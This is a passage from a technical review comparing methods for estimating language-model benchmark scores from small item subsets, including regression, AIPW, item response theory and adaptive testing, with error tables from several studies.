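The sums cover every pair of questions q and q′, where the first model answered q and the second answered q′. The weight k is large when the two questions are similar, and s measures how similar the responses r and r′ are. Responses to two nearly identical algebra problems therefore count much more than responses to an algebra problem and a legal question.

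PKPS uses these similarities to place the models on an eight-dimensional map, where models that respond alike are close together. It predicts a target model's score on a task from the scores of the target's five nearest neighbours. In the tests, Helm and colleagues excluded neighbours from the target's own developer so that closely related models couldn't make the predictions look more accurate. PKPS estimates no item parameters, so it avoids the problem of infinite estimates.

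The most relevant test for model efficiency hid about half of the pairs of model and task and used only half of the available questions for the rest. PKPS then predicted the hidden scores. Its rival was the matrix-completion method from Zeng and Papailiopoulos's BenchPress, which uses scores alone. One set of data came from HELM and the other from Every Eval Ever. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

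| Data and number of models | Matrix completion | PKPS |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, 10 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| HELM, 93 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Every Eval Ever, 10 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| Every Eval Ever, 45 | 9.6 | 7.0 |

PKPS has the clearer advantage on Every Eval Ever, where its error with ten models is lower than matrix completion's with 45. On HELM, its advantage disappears when all the models are available. An error of 12 points is also large, since asking the target model eight questions per task and averaging its answers gave an error of 9.2 points in another test on the same HELM tasks.

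Helm and colleagues also report that with one question per task, PKPS had an error of 13.7 points on HELM, compared with 29.2 for the plain score and 34.8 for IRT. This doesn't show that PKPS needs fewer source models, because the predictions used the other models' scores on the full tasks. The comparison also puts IRT at a disadvantage, because each model answered its own random questions, while this version of IRT could estimate difficulties only from a block of items that the same models had all answered. IRT in general can skip missing answers, as long as the questions answered by different models overlap enough.

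PKPS requires the text of the responses, but most large public leaderboards publish only scores. Embedding about 38,000 questions and responses from Every Eval Ever costs less than $2. Helm and colleagues hid results at random, but developers choose which benchmarks to run and report, so predictions from real records may be worse.

### Using the questions alone

*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses no source models. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science the question requires. Scales++ groups questions with similar ratings and picks one from each group for the target model to answer.

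It then makes two estimates of the full score. One is an average of the target's answers, weighted by the size of each group. The other uses 16 small regressions, one for each scale, to predict from the ratings which of the remaining questions the target would get right. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two, with weights based on their estimated bias and variance.

Bean and colleagues tested Scales++ on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which have 28,659 items in all. The targets were the 95 newest models in their data. GP-IRT could learn from the other 300, while Scales++ and random sampling used none. The average errors in percentage points were:

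| Items answered | Random items | GP-IRT | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Scales++ clearly outperforms random sampling only with 71 items. With more, the two are about equal, and random sampling doesn't need the ratings. GP-IRT does worse than random sampling with 143 or more items, despite its 300 source models. One reason may be that its IRT model has three abilities, so it estimates several discriminations for every item. Bean and colleagues note that the creators of metabench, another method for shortening the leaderboard, consider about 300 models too few for such a fit and used more than 5,000.

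Scales++ is most useful for a benchmark with no public record of models' answers. Bean and colleagues tried it on Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of very hard questions for which they found no such record. They had to run six leading models on the whole benchmark to check the predictions. With 1% of the questions, the average error was 3.5 points for Scales++ and 5.3 for random sampling. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2, a difference no larger than the standard error of either figure.

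The ratings also have to distinguish the questions from one another. In GSM8K, only 52% of the questions have a unique set of ratings, compared with at least 84% in each of the leaderboard's other benchmarks.

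## Fixed subsets judged by the criteria

Fixed-subset methods differ in how they select items and how they turn the answers into a score. Early work focused mostly on selection. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 suggest that scoring matters more than selection, and that both matter less than whether the target model is stronger than the source models.

### Plain and weighted averages

The simplest method averages a model's scores on a random sample of n items. With 50 items, the estimate for a model that scores 70% is off by about 5.2 percentage points on average.

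AnchorPoints looks for items that can stand in for others:

1. It describes each item by its column in the response matrix.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the items into n groups with similar columns.
3. The most central item of each group goes into the subset.
4. The score is a weighted average of the target model's answers. The weight of each answer is the share of the benchmark's items in that group.

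For example, a benchmark of 100 items might fall into groups of 50, 30 and 20. A target model that solves the central items of the first and third groups but not the second scores (50 + 20) / 100 = 70%.

This works if the target model performs similarly on the items within a group, as the source models did. Uneven groups also make the score noisier, because half of the score can depend on a single answer. If the answers are independent and equally uncertain, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of 1/Σw² items, where the w are the weights. In this example, that is 2.6 items instead of 3.

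A second version of AnchorPoints drops the weights. It uses linear regression to predict the target model's result on each item outside the subset and averages the predictions.

### Subsets built with item response theory

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo and colleagues note that grouping items by which models solved them works well in some settings but can be unreliable. They instead fit an IRT model to the source models' answers, group the items by estimated discrimination and difficulty, and again take the most central item of each group.

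They turn the answers into a score in two ways. The first, P-IRT, is the item-by-item calculation described under predictive power. It uses real answers for the subset and IRT probabilities for all the other items.

The second, GP-IRT, mixes this with an AnchorPoints-style weighted average:

GP-IRT score = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × P-IRT score

λ = bias² / (bias² + σ²/4n)

Bowyer and colleagues explain how to set λ from the bias of the IRT predictions and the variance σ² of the source models' answers. The bias is the predictions' typical error, which the method estimates by fitting IRT to half of the source models and checking it on the other half. With a bias of 3 points and a variance of 0.24, λ is 0.27 for 25 items and 0.6 for 100. GP-IRT therefore relies mainly on IRT when the subset is small and gives more weight to the target model's own answers as the subset grows.

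In 2024, Polo and colleagues used 100 selected items to estimate models' accuracy on all 14,000 items in MMLU, with an average error below 2 points. A random sample of 100 items would be off by about 3.7 points on average for a model that scores 70%.

Kipnis and colleagues' metabench (2025) also uses IRT, but it divides the source models' abilities into n bands with equal numbers of models and picks the item with the most Fisher information at each band's level, so the subset has informative items for weak, average and strong models. With four bands and normally distributed abilities, the middles of the bands would be near −1.2, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.2. A generalized additive model, a type of regression that can fit curves, then predicts the full score. Bowyer and colleagues found that metabench tends to do poorly with 15 to 50 source models, because it needs many more for a good IRT fit.

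### Regression on the answers

Regression skips the IRT model and learns directly how answers to the subset relate to the full score:

predicted score = w₀ + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The source models provide the examples, since their answers and their full scores are both known. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

sum of squared errors on the source models + c × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

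The second term keeps the weights small, and the tester tunes its constant c. Without this term, a regression with 50 items and only 30 source models could fit those models perfectly in many different ways, most of which would be useless for a new model.

The items can be a random sample. A more laborious method is to draw 10,000 random subsets, fit a regression to each, and keep the subset that best predicts the scores of source models left out of the fit.

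Bowyer and colleagues choose the items with minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), an existing technique for selecting the inputs to a statistical model. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one result reveals about another. If half of the models solve an item, and exactly the same models solve a second one, the two items share 1 bit. If the results are unrelated, they share 0. An item's relevance is its mutual information with the full score, and its redundancy is its average mutual information with the items already in the subset. The procedure has three steps:

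1. Start with the most relevant item.
2. For each remaining item, divide its relevance by its redundancy.
3. Add the item with the highest ratio, and return to step 2 until the subset has n items.

An item with a relevance of 0.30 bits and a redundancy of 0.20 has a relevance-to-redundancy ratio of 1.5. Another with a relevance of 0.20 and a redundancy of 0.05 has a ratio of 4, so the method selects it first. The second item provides less information about the full score on its own, but less of that information overlaps with the items already selected.

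For the scoring, Bowyer and colleagues prefer kernel ridge regression, which can also take pairs of items into account. Solving two particular items may be stronger evidence of a high score than the two separate weights would suggest. A subset of 50 items has 1,225 pairs, but the method never has to list them. It compares the target model with each source model instead:

predicted score = Σ αⱼ(cⱼ + 1)²

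Here cⱼ is the number of subset items that both the target and source model j solved, and αⱼ is the weight the regression learns for model j. Squaring introduces the pairs.

### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) is the broadest independent comparison. Zhang and Hardt also worked on the fine-tuning study described under validity, but the RepCore team is different. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Eighteen were language benchmarks, ranging from older language-understanding tests to MMLU-Pro, and one was ImageNet, an image-recognition test. They had full results for 83 to 448 models per benchmark, and every target model answered 50 items.

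They ran two versions of the experiment, each 100 times. To test interpolation, they used a random 75% of the models as source models and the rest as targets, so the two groups were alike. To test extrapolation, they ranked the models by full score and used the bottom half as source models and the top 30% as targets, so every target was stronger than every source model.

These are the average errors in the total score, in percentage points:

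| Method, with 50 items | Targets like the source models | Targets stronger than all source models |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| AnchorPoints, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

(AIPW is a correction to the random-sample average that Zhang and colleagues brought in from statistics.)

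When the targets resembled the source models, ridge regression on random items beat GP-IRT, the best earlier method. Searching through 10,000 subsets lowered the error by only another 0.2 points. AnchorPoints, which selects its items carefully and then averages, did no better than random sampling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success comes mainly from learning to predict the full score, and that the choice of items plays a minor role. Ridge regression is also much faster to fit, taking 0.02 seconds on ImageNet compared with 29 minutes for GP-IRT.

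The best methods became some of the worst when the target models were stronger. The error of ridge regression on random items rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points, which is about three times the error of a plain average over the same number of random items. GP-IRT degraded less, but it no longer beat random sampling.

### Why regression fails on stronger models

A regression can learn how much an item contributes to the score only if the source models' answers to it differ. For example, if no source model can solve four of a benchmark's ten items, the columns for those four contain only zeros, so ridge regression gives them a weight of zero. The other six get weights of about 10 points each. A new model that solves all ten items then gets a predicted score of about 60%, although its true score is 100%.

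Regression also pulls its predictions towards the average source model. Take source models that average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a simplified regression that uses only the share of 50 random items a model solves. For a typical source model, that share has a standard error of 6.9 points. The best linear prediction for models of this kind is

predicted score = 40 + 0.68 × (observed share − 40)

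where 0.68 is 10² / (10² + 6.9²). For models like the source models this is an improvement, because it cuts the typical error from 6.9 points to 5.7. But a target model that really scores 80% would get a prediction of about 67% on average.

Using more items reduces the pull towards the average, but it doesn't help with items that no source model solved. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with stronger targets, going from 50 items to 200 cut the error of random sampling from 4.6 points to 2.0, but that of ridge regression only from 13.6 to 11.1. Most of ridge regression's error is therefore a systematic underestimate, or close to one, that a larger subset won't remove.

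IRT is less vulnerable, probably because it doesn't limit a model's estimated ability to the range of the source models. A target that solves hard items gets a higher ability estimate, which raises its predicted chance of solving every other item. GP-IRT also mixes in the weighted average, which isn't calculated from the source models' scores. But the estimated difficulty of an item that no source model solved is still mostly a guess. With 200 items, GP-IRT had an error of 2.5 points, which was worse than random sampling.

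A tester who uses a random subset can check for this problem, because a model's average score on a random subset is an unbiased estimate of its full-benchmark score, however strong the model is. If the regression predicts a score far below that average, say by more than two standard errors, the target model is probably outside the range where the regression works.

### How AIPW avoids the problem

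The letters stand for augmented inverse propensity weighting, a technique that statisticians developed for missing data. Here the missing data are the target model's answers to the items it was never asked. Zhang and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. The target model answers n random items.
2. A ridge regression learns to predict the target's result on an item from the source models' results on the same item. Its training examples are the n items the target has answered.
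3. The regression predicts the target's result on every item in the benchmark.
4. The method uses these predictions to correct the plain average.

In symbols, with N items in the benchmark:

AIPW score = average answer on asked items + ((N − n)/N) × (average prediction on unasked items − average prediction on asked items)

The correction adjusts for samples that happen to be too easy or too hard. Say a target model solves 80% of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 80% on those items but 76% on the other 950, which suggests the sample was slightly easy. The AIPW score is 80 − 0.95 × 4 = 76.2%.

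Prediction errors that make ordinary regression inaccurate have little effect on AIPW. If every prediction were 20 points too low, both averages would drop by 20 points, and the score would still be 76.2%. AIPW's regression is also fitted to the target model's own answers, whereas the earlier one is fitted to the source models' full scores, so AIPW doesn't assume that scores above the source models' range are unlikely. If the source models' results don't help predict the target's, the correction is close to zero and AIPW becomes ordinary random sampling.

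The same property limits how much AIPW can improve on random sampling. On a benchmark much larger than the subset, AIPW can remove at most a fraction ρ² of the sampling variance, where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual answers. Zhang and colleagues report that AIPW's average error was 30.4% lower than random sampling's when the targets resembled the source models, and 12.6% lower when the targets were stronger. The formula implies correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.5 in these two cases. With stronger targets, AIPW still beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its advantage was only 2.3% with 200 items.

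AIPW also depends on how similar the target is to the source models. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models are right or wrong on the same items, beyond what their scores alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of items by chance, so if they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. Almost every method except random sampling tended to have larger errors on target models with low similarity to the source models. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than random sampling with 100, but a higher error on the least similar models.

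### Is it better to ask twice as many random items?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method outperforms random sampling with twice as many items, even when the targets resemble the source models, but their own results contradict this. If the conclusion were true, anyone who could run 100 items instead of 50 could ignore all of these methods.

With 100 items, random sampling had an average error of 3.3 points. Three methods did better with 50: ridge regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets (2.7), ridge regression on random items (2.9), and a method that optimizes the items and the weights together (3.0). GP-IRT and AIPW tied with random sampling at 3.3. By the square-root rule, random sampling would need about 130 items to match ridge regression on 50 random items.

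The claim does hold for stronger targets. For them, AIPW had the lowest error with 50 items, at 4.0 points, while random sampling with 100 items had an error of 3.1 points.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference abstract neither repeats nor corrects the claim, but it describes the results for stronger targets a little differently. The June 2025 abstract reports that none of the earlier methods consistently beats a simple average for these targets, while the conference abstract reports that few methods beat it.

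Doubling a random sample is still a good option when items are cheap to run. It requires no source models, so the tester doesn't have to worry about whether the target resembles them. For an agent benchmark where every task costs several dollars, a fixed subset that saves more than half of the items may be worth the risk that the target differs from the source models.

### The case for regression

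Bowyer and colleagues agree that regression is the wrong tool for models stronger than its source models, but they argue that much everyday testing doesn't involve such models. A developer who follows a model through training, or compares variants of a mid-sized model, is usually working in a range that existing models already cover. For these cases they recommend mRMR with kernel ridge regression.

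They used many of the same answers as Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, from 13 language benchmarks. They tested 15, 30 or 50 source models, chosen from ten bands across the whole range of scores, and subsets of 5%, 10% or 15% of the items. Their method had the lowest errors and ranked the models best, except with very few source models. Kernel ridge regression also improved the predictions from subsets chosen with AnchorPoints and *tinyBenchmarks*.

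mRMR was also more likely than the other competitive methods to choose the same items when the source models changed. AnchorPoints was so unstable on ARC Challenge that its predictions fell into two clusters, depending on the source models. Stability matters for a published test because two laboratories with different source models could otherwise choose quite different subsets of the same benchmark.

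Bowyer and colleagues then ran their own test of the weakness on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each subset contained 10% of a benchmark's items, from 54 for the smallest benchmark to about 1,200 for MMLU-Pro. As in the earlier study, the stronger targets were the top 30% of models, and the source models came from the bottom half. Errors are in percentage points, and τ is Kendall's rank correlation with the full results.

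| Method | Error, similar targets | Error, stronger targets | τ, similar targets | τ, stronger targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge | 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel ridge | 1.9 | 10.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| GP-IRT | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| AnchorPoints | 3.8 | 9.0 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Random items, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

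With similar targets, mRMR and kernel ridge regression together nearly halve the error of random sampling. Ridge regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets lowers the error from 2.8 points to 1.9. Replacing those items with mRMR's lowers it to 1.8, and switching to kernel ridge regression lowers it to 1.5. Careful item selection therefore helps, but much less than regression, which fits what Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found.

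With stronger targets, the same method has more than three times the error of random sampling. In the earlier study, the test with stronger targets had fewer source models than the other test, which could have hurt the regressions. Bowyer and colleagues used 30 source models in both tests, so a difference in the number of source models can't explain the larger error here.

The rankings also get worse. A τ of 0.84 means that the method puts about 8% of pairs in the wrong order, and a τ of 0.51 means about 24%. This is probably because mRMR favours items of medium difficulty for the source models. Strong models solve nearly all of these items, which leaves little to tell those models apart. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using their subsets for models that might pass or fail every item. The top 30% of models are also closer together and should be somewhat harder to rank, but that isn't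 the main reason, because random sampling barely got worse. A uniform error in the regression wouldn't explain the drop either, since scoring every strong model 10 points too low would preserve their order.

AnchorPoints did much worse here than in the earlier study, where its error with stronger targets was only a point higher than that of random sampling. One plausible reason is the small number of source models. If all 30 weak models fail the same fifth of the benchmark, those items have identical columns and may be grouped together, which would make the target's answer to a single item worth 20 points.

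A milder test used source models from the bottom 70% and targets from the top 30%, so the weakest targets were just above the best source models. mRMR with kernel ridge regression still had an error of 7.6 points, compared with 3.1 for random sampling. Updating the source models regularly would help but might not be enough. These errors are averages over all the targets, though, and the method may still work well for a target only slightly better than the best source model. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that regression remained better than random sampling for targets close to the source models' range and got worse as the targets' accuracy rose beyond it.

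Models from a new developer seem to be much less of a problem than stronger models. Bowyer and colleagues also held out entire families, such as all Qwen models or all of Meta's Llama models, and used them only as targets. On six benchmarks, the average error of mRMR with kernel ridge regression was 1.5 points in both the ordinary test and the held-out test, while GP-IRT's rose slightly from 1.8 to 2.1 points. The test covered only five families, all of them open models, so the methods could still make poor predictions for a model built in a very different way.

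The advantage of mRMR is less clear when items don't have right-or-wrong marks. On summarization tasks with continuous scores, it was not consistently better than searching through random subsets. Bowyer and colleagues also tested programming tasks scored by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They chose subsets using single-attempt results, then used them to predict results for up to 64 attempts. Ridge regression on AnchorPoints' items did best for the two larger subset sizes. An item of medium difficulty with one attempt can be easy with 64. AnchorPoints picks items that represent the whole benchmark, including hard ones that separate the models only when they get many attempts.

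### Which criteria these studies tested

Both studies tested predictive power for the full score, and Bowyer and colleagues also tested it for rankings. Neither study reports how well the methods predict single answers, which is what Xu and colleagues mean by predictive power. Both studies also tested item efficiency by comparing errors at several subset sizes.

Neither tested validity across datasets. Using 19 benchmarks shows that a result isn't specific to one of them, but each subset was compared only with the benchmark it came from. Neither checked whether a model's score on a subset of one mathematics test predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

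Zhang and colleagues didn't test model efficiency, since they fixed the share of models that served as source models in each experiment. Bowyer and colleagues varied the number of source models and judged model efficiency by the errors in predicted scores, whereas Xu and colleagues measured the errors in item parameters. None of the four criteria covers whether the target models are similar to the source models or stronger than them. Ridge regression on random items had almost five times as much error when the targets were stronger.

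## Adaptive tests judged by the criteria

Adaptive tests match items to each model's estimated ability, which a fixed subset can't do. The gains are largest on very short tests and depend on calibration that covers the target model's ability level.

### One model through the loop

Nearly all adaptive tests follow the same loop:

1. Start with a guess at the model's ability, usually 0, the average of the source models.
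2. Ask the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
3. Estimate ability again from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

With a standard normal prior, the most plausible ability in step 3 is the θ that satisfies

θ = Σ a(y − P)

The sum covers the items answered so far, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of a right answer at ability θ. The standard error is 1/√(1 + total information), where the 1 comes from the prior.

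Suppose a bank holds five calibrated items:

| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A new model starts at ability 0 with a standard error of 1. Its test then runs like this:

| Step | Item asked | Information at current estimate | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
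| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | right | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.71 | right | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.82 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.34 | right | 0.99 | 0.55 |

At step 2, item 3's difficulty matches the estimated ability almost perfectly, but item 4 provides twice as much information because it discriminates better. The wrong answer at step 3 lowers the ability estimate only slightly, since the model had only a 29% chance of solving item 5. By step 4 the most informative items have been used, and the best remaining one provides 0.34 units of information. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take about 14 more well-matched items with a discrimination of 1.5.

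The share of right answers in an adaptive test is a poor measure of a model's ability. Each model gets items near its own level, so strong and weak models both tend to get about half of them right. Ling and colleagues note that adaptively chosen items may no longer represent the benchmark, so the score needs a correction. One option is P-IRT, which uses the model's estimated ability to predict how it would do on all the other items.

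Adaptive tests differ in how they choose items. Zheng and colleagues picked the first item at random. In ATLAS, Li and colleagues chose randomly among the five most informative items so that the tests didn't all use the same few. On average, two models' tests shared only 11% to 23% of their items. This makes it hard to compare two models item by item, and any comparison of their abilities depends on the calibration being right.

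### An early version calibrated on students

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Measuring the Cognitive Ability of LLMs*, applied adaptive testing to language models early on. They calibrated their items on students' answers to questions in computer science, mathematics and programming, which put models and students on one scale. GPT-4 ranked above the five other models they tested, at about the level of a middling student.

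Questions that are hard for students aren't always hard for models. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this in a later version of the paper, giving the example of models that have trouble comparing 9.12 and 9.9. The student data were also sparse. The mathematics set had 107,674 students but only 176,155 answers, or 1.6 per student, and a student who answers one question provides almost no evidence about how well that question separates strong students from weak ones. One geometry question had an estimated discrimination of −2.75, which would mean that better students were more likely to get it wrong. The later studies calibrate on models' answers instead.

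### Fluid Benchmarking: scoring and selection apart

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated Fluid Benchmarking on 102 source models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, separately for each of its six benchmarks. They left out fine-tuned and merged models, which form clusters of near-copies, and all relatives of the models they planned to test. They then tested snapshots of six models taken during training, with 61 to 94 snapshots per model.

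The Fluid Benchmarking paper compares three conditions. The first uses random items and scores models by plain accuracy. The second also uses random items but estimates ability with IRT. The third, Fluid Benchmarking itself, estimates ability in the same way but chooses the items adaptively. Comparing the second condition with the other two shows how much of the gain comes from scoring and how much from item selection.

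One measure is rank distance, the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its accuracy rank on a related one. The other is total variation, which measures how much a training curve jumps about:

total variation = n/(n − 1) × (sum of all changes between neighbouring snapshots, ignoring sign) / (change from first to last snapshot)

Here n is the number of snapshots. A curve that rises steadily has a total variation just above 1. If four snapshots score 40, 44, 42 and 50, the absolute changes add up to 14 and the overall gain is 10, so the total variation is 4/3 × 1.4, or about 1.9.

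| Measure (lower is better) | Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Rank distance | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Total variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Total variation | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Total variation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
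| Total variation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

IRT scoring brings most of the gain in validity. With 10 items it cuts the rank distance by 5.9 places, and adaptive selection cuts it by another 4.0. With 100 items the two gains are 6.3 and 1.9 places, and with 500 items selection adds almost nothing. (The figures are somewhat noisy. Random sampling did worse with 100 items than with 50, which more data shouldn't cause.)

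For variance, by contrast, adaptive selection usually helps more than IRT scoring. With 50 items, total variation falls by 12.6 points, and selection accounts for 9.2 of them. With 500 items, IRT scoring alone makes the curves slightly rougher. The exception is the 10-item test, where scoring contributes 10.8 points and selection 7.5.

Total variation is an unreliable measure because it divides by the overall change. Plain accuracy on the full benchmarks had a total variation of 23.8, more than twice that of 500 random items, even though a complete run has no sampling error. This is probably because some models barely improved on some benchmarks, which left the divisor close to zero. Hofmann and colleagues' measure of saturation doesn't have this problem. It is the rank correlation between a snapshot's position in training and its result, so a curve that always rises gets a value of 1. With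 50 items, it was 0.62 for accuracy on random items, 0.69 for IRT on random items and 0.86 for Fluid Benchmarking. Full-benchmark accuracy reached 0.85. Adaptive selection therefore seems to produce smoother curves, but the large ratios in total variation probably exaggerate the benefit.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared Fluid Benchmarking with published fixed subsets of the same size:

| Fixed subset | Items | Rank distance, subset | Rank distance, Fluid | Total variation, subset | Total variation, Fluid |
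|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnchorPoints | 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| AnchorPoints | 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| metabench | 143 on average | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

AnchorPoints did no better than random items scored by accuracy. With 50 items, its figures are identical to those for random items on both measures, which is either a coincidence or an error in one of the tables. The two subsets built with IRT come close to Fluid Benchmarking on rank distance, and metabench nearly ties with it. Someone who only wants valid rankings of finished models could therefore use metabench's items without selecting items adaptively. At this length, the reason to use adaptive selection is that it produces smoother curves.

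Adaptive selection also avoids mislabelled questions. Using an existing set of corrections to MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in a random sample of 100, but only 0.01 in an adaptive test of the same length. Strong models are often marked wrong on a question with a wrong answer key, so the question has low discrimination and the procedure almost never picks it.

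### Does item response theory make results noisier?

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) had warned against IRT-based subsets a year earlier in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, under the heading "The false promise of item response theory for LLMs". They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random initialization, so differences between their scores are noise when comparing training methods. The table gives the standard deviation of these scores in percentage points, on the full benchmark and with the 100 items from *tinyBenchmarks*. The last column is a rough upper limit for 100 random items. It assumes that chance differences between the models are independent across items, so that the standard deviation grows by the square-root rule as the test gets shorter.

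| Benchmark | Full benchmark | Plain score on the 100 items | Full *tinyBenchmarks* estimate | Upper limit for 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 2.1 |

On HellaSwag, the noise was about ten times as large with the short test as with the full benchmark. Training curves were also less steady, and among 70 models, the short test reversed the order of up to 12% of pairs. Madaan and colleagues conclude that these subsets are fine for estimating a model's score but risky for comparing models.

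The warning is sound, but most of the extra noise may come from asking 100 questions instead of thousands. Madaan and colleagues compared the subsets only with full benchmarks, and random subsets of the same size could have been about as noisy, as the last column shows.

Hofmann and colleagues made the missing comparison and confirmed the complaint. The *tinyBenchmarks* subsets had a total variation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for random items. They attribute this to using the same items for every model rather than to IRT itself. The main evidence is that the adaptive version, which also uses IRT, reduced total variation to 6.1.

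Their results for single benchmarks make IRT look less innocent. With 100 random items, switching from accuracy to IRT raised total variation on three of the six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 10.2 | 7.9 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K | 22.2 | 28.9 | 9.1 |
| HellaSwag | 3.8 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| MMLU | 49.7 | 20.8 | 6.3 |
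| TruthfulQA | 18.1 | 15.1 | 9.8 |
| WinoGrande | 14.6 | 22.1 | 5.8 |

The average improved only because of MMLU. Without it, IRT scoring would have raised total variation from 13.8 to 17.2. This may be because IRT gives more weight to highly discriminating items, and a random sample may contain only a few of them, so the estimate depends heavily on a few answers. An adaptive test is made up almost entirely of such items. Adaptive selection had the lowest total variation on all six benchmarks, so Hofmann and colleagues are right that it solves the problem, though they understate how poorly IRT scoring can work without it.

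Madaan and colleagues measured differences between separately trained models, while Hofmann and colleagues measured differences between neighbouring snapshots of one model. Neither study checked whether an adaptive test can distinguish two training methods that differ by half a point.

### Scores of finished models

Li and colleagues studied finished models in ATLAS, using over 3,000 of them for calibration. On HellaSwag, ATLAS predicted the percentage of right answers with an average error of 2.0 points, using 41 items. Of the two fixed subsets, *tinyBenchmarks* was off by 1.9 points with 97 items and metabench by 5.0 with 93. ATLAS therefore roughly matched *tinyBenchmarks* with fewer than half the items.

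On WinoGrande, every method was off by 4.8 to 5.4 points, including random selection of 100 items, which was off by 4.9. This is worse than simply taking the percentage correct on 100 random items, which would be off by at most 4.0 points on average, whatever the model's true score. Li and colleagues converted all the ability estimates into percentages with P-IRT, and this conversion probably added more error than a better choice of items could remove.

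Adaptive tests can also handle tasks that aren't marked right or wrong. In the text-generation experiment by Balkır and colleagues, the adaptive test used 2% of the full budget, and its Kendall's τ with the full ranking was 0.13 higher than that of random sampling.

### Two studies of safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests. They are a harder case for IRT because many models behave safely on nearly every item, so few items distinguish between models. Two teams tried adaptive testing on safety benchmarks in 2026.

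In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models, including commercial ones, on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. They split the models at random 20 times, each time using three quarters for calibration and the rest as targets. They used a regression to predict the full score from the short test's results. They applied the same regression to random subsets of items, so the comparison isolates the effect of item choice.

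With about ten items, the adaptive test's error was 18% to 34% lower than a random subset's on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The first two test whether models refuse harmful requests, and the third tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. With 25 items, its error was 4% to 21% lower. By 50 items, random sampling matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

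The study reports savings of 97% to 99%, but those are relative to running the full benchmark. If the error of random sampling falls with the square root of the number of items, an error 18% to 34% lower means that ten adaptive items are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. On HarmBench, which has 296 usable items, using 23 random items would already save 92%.

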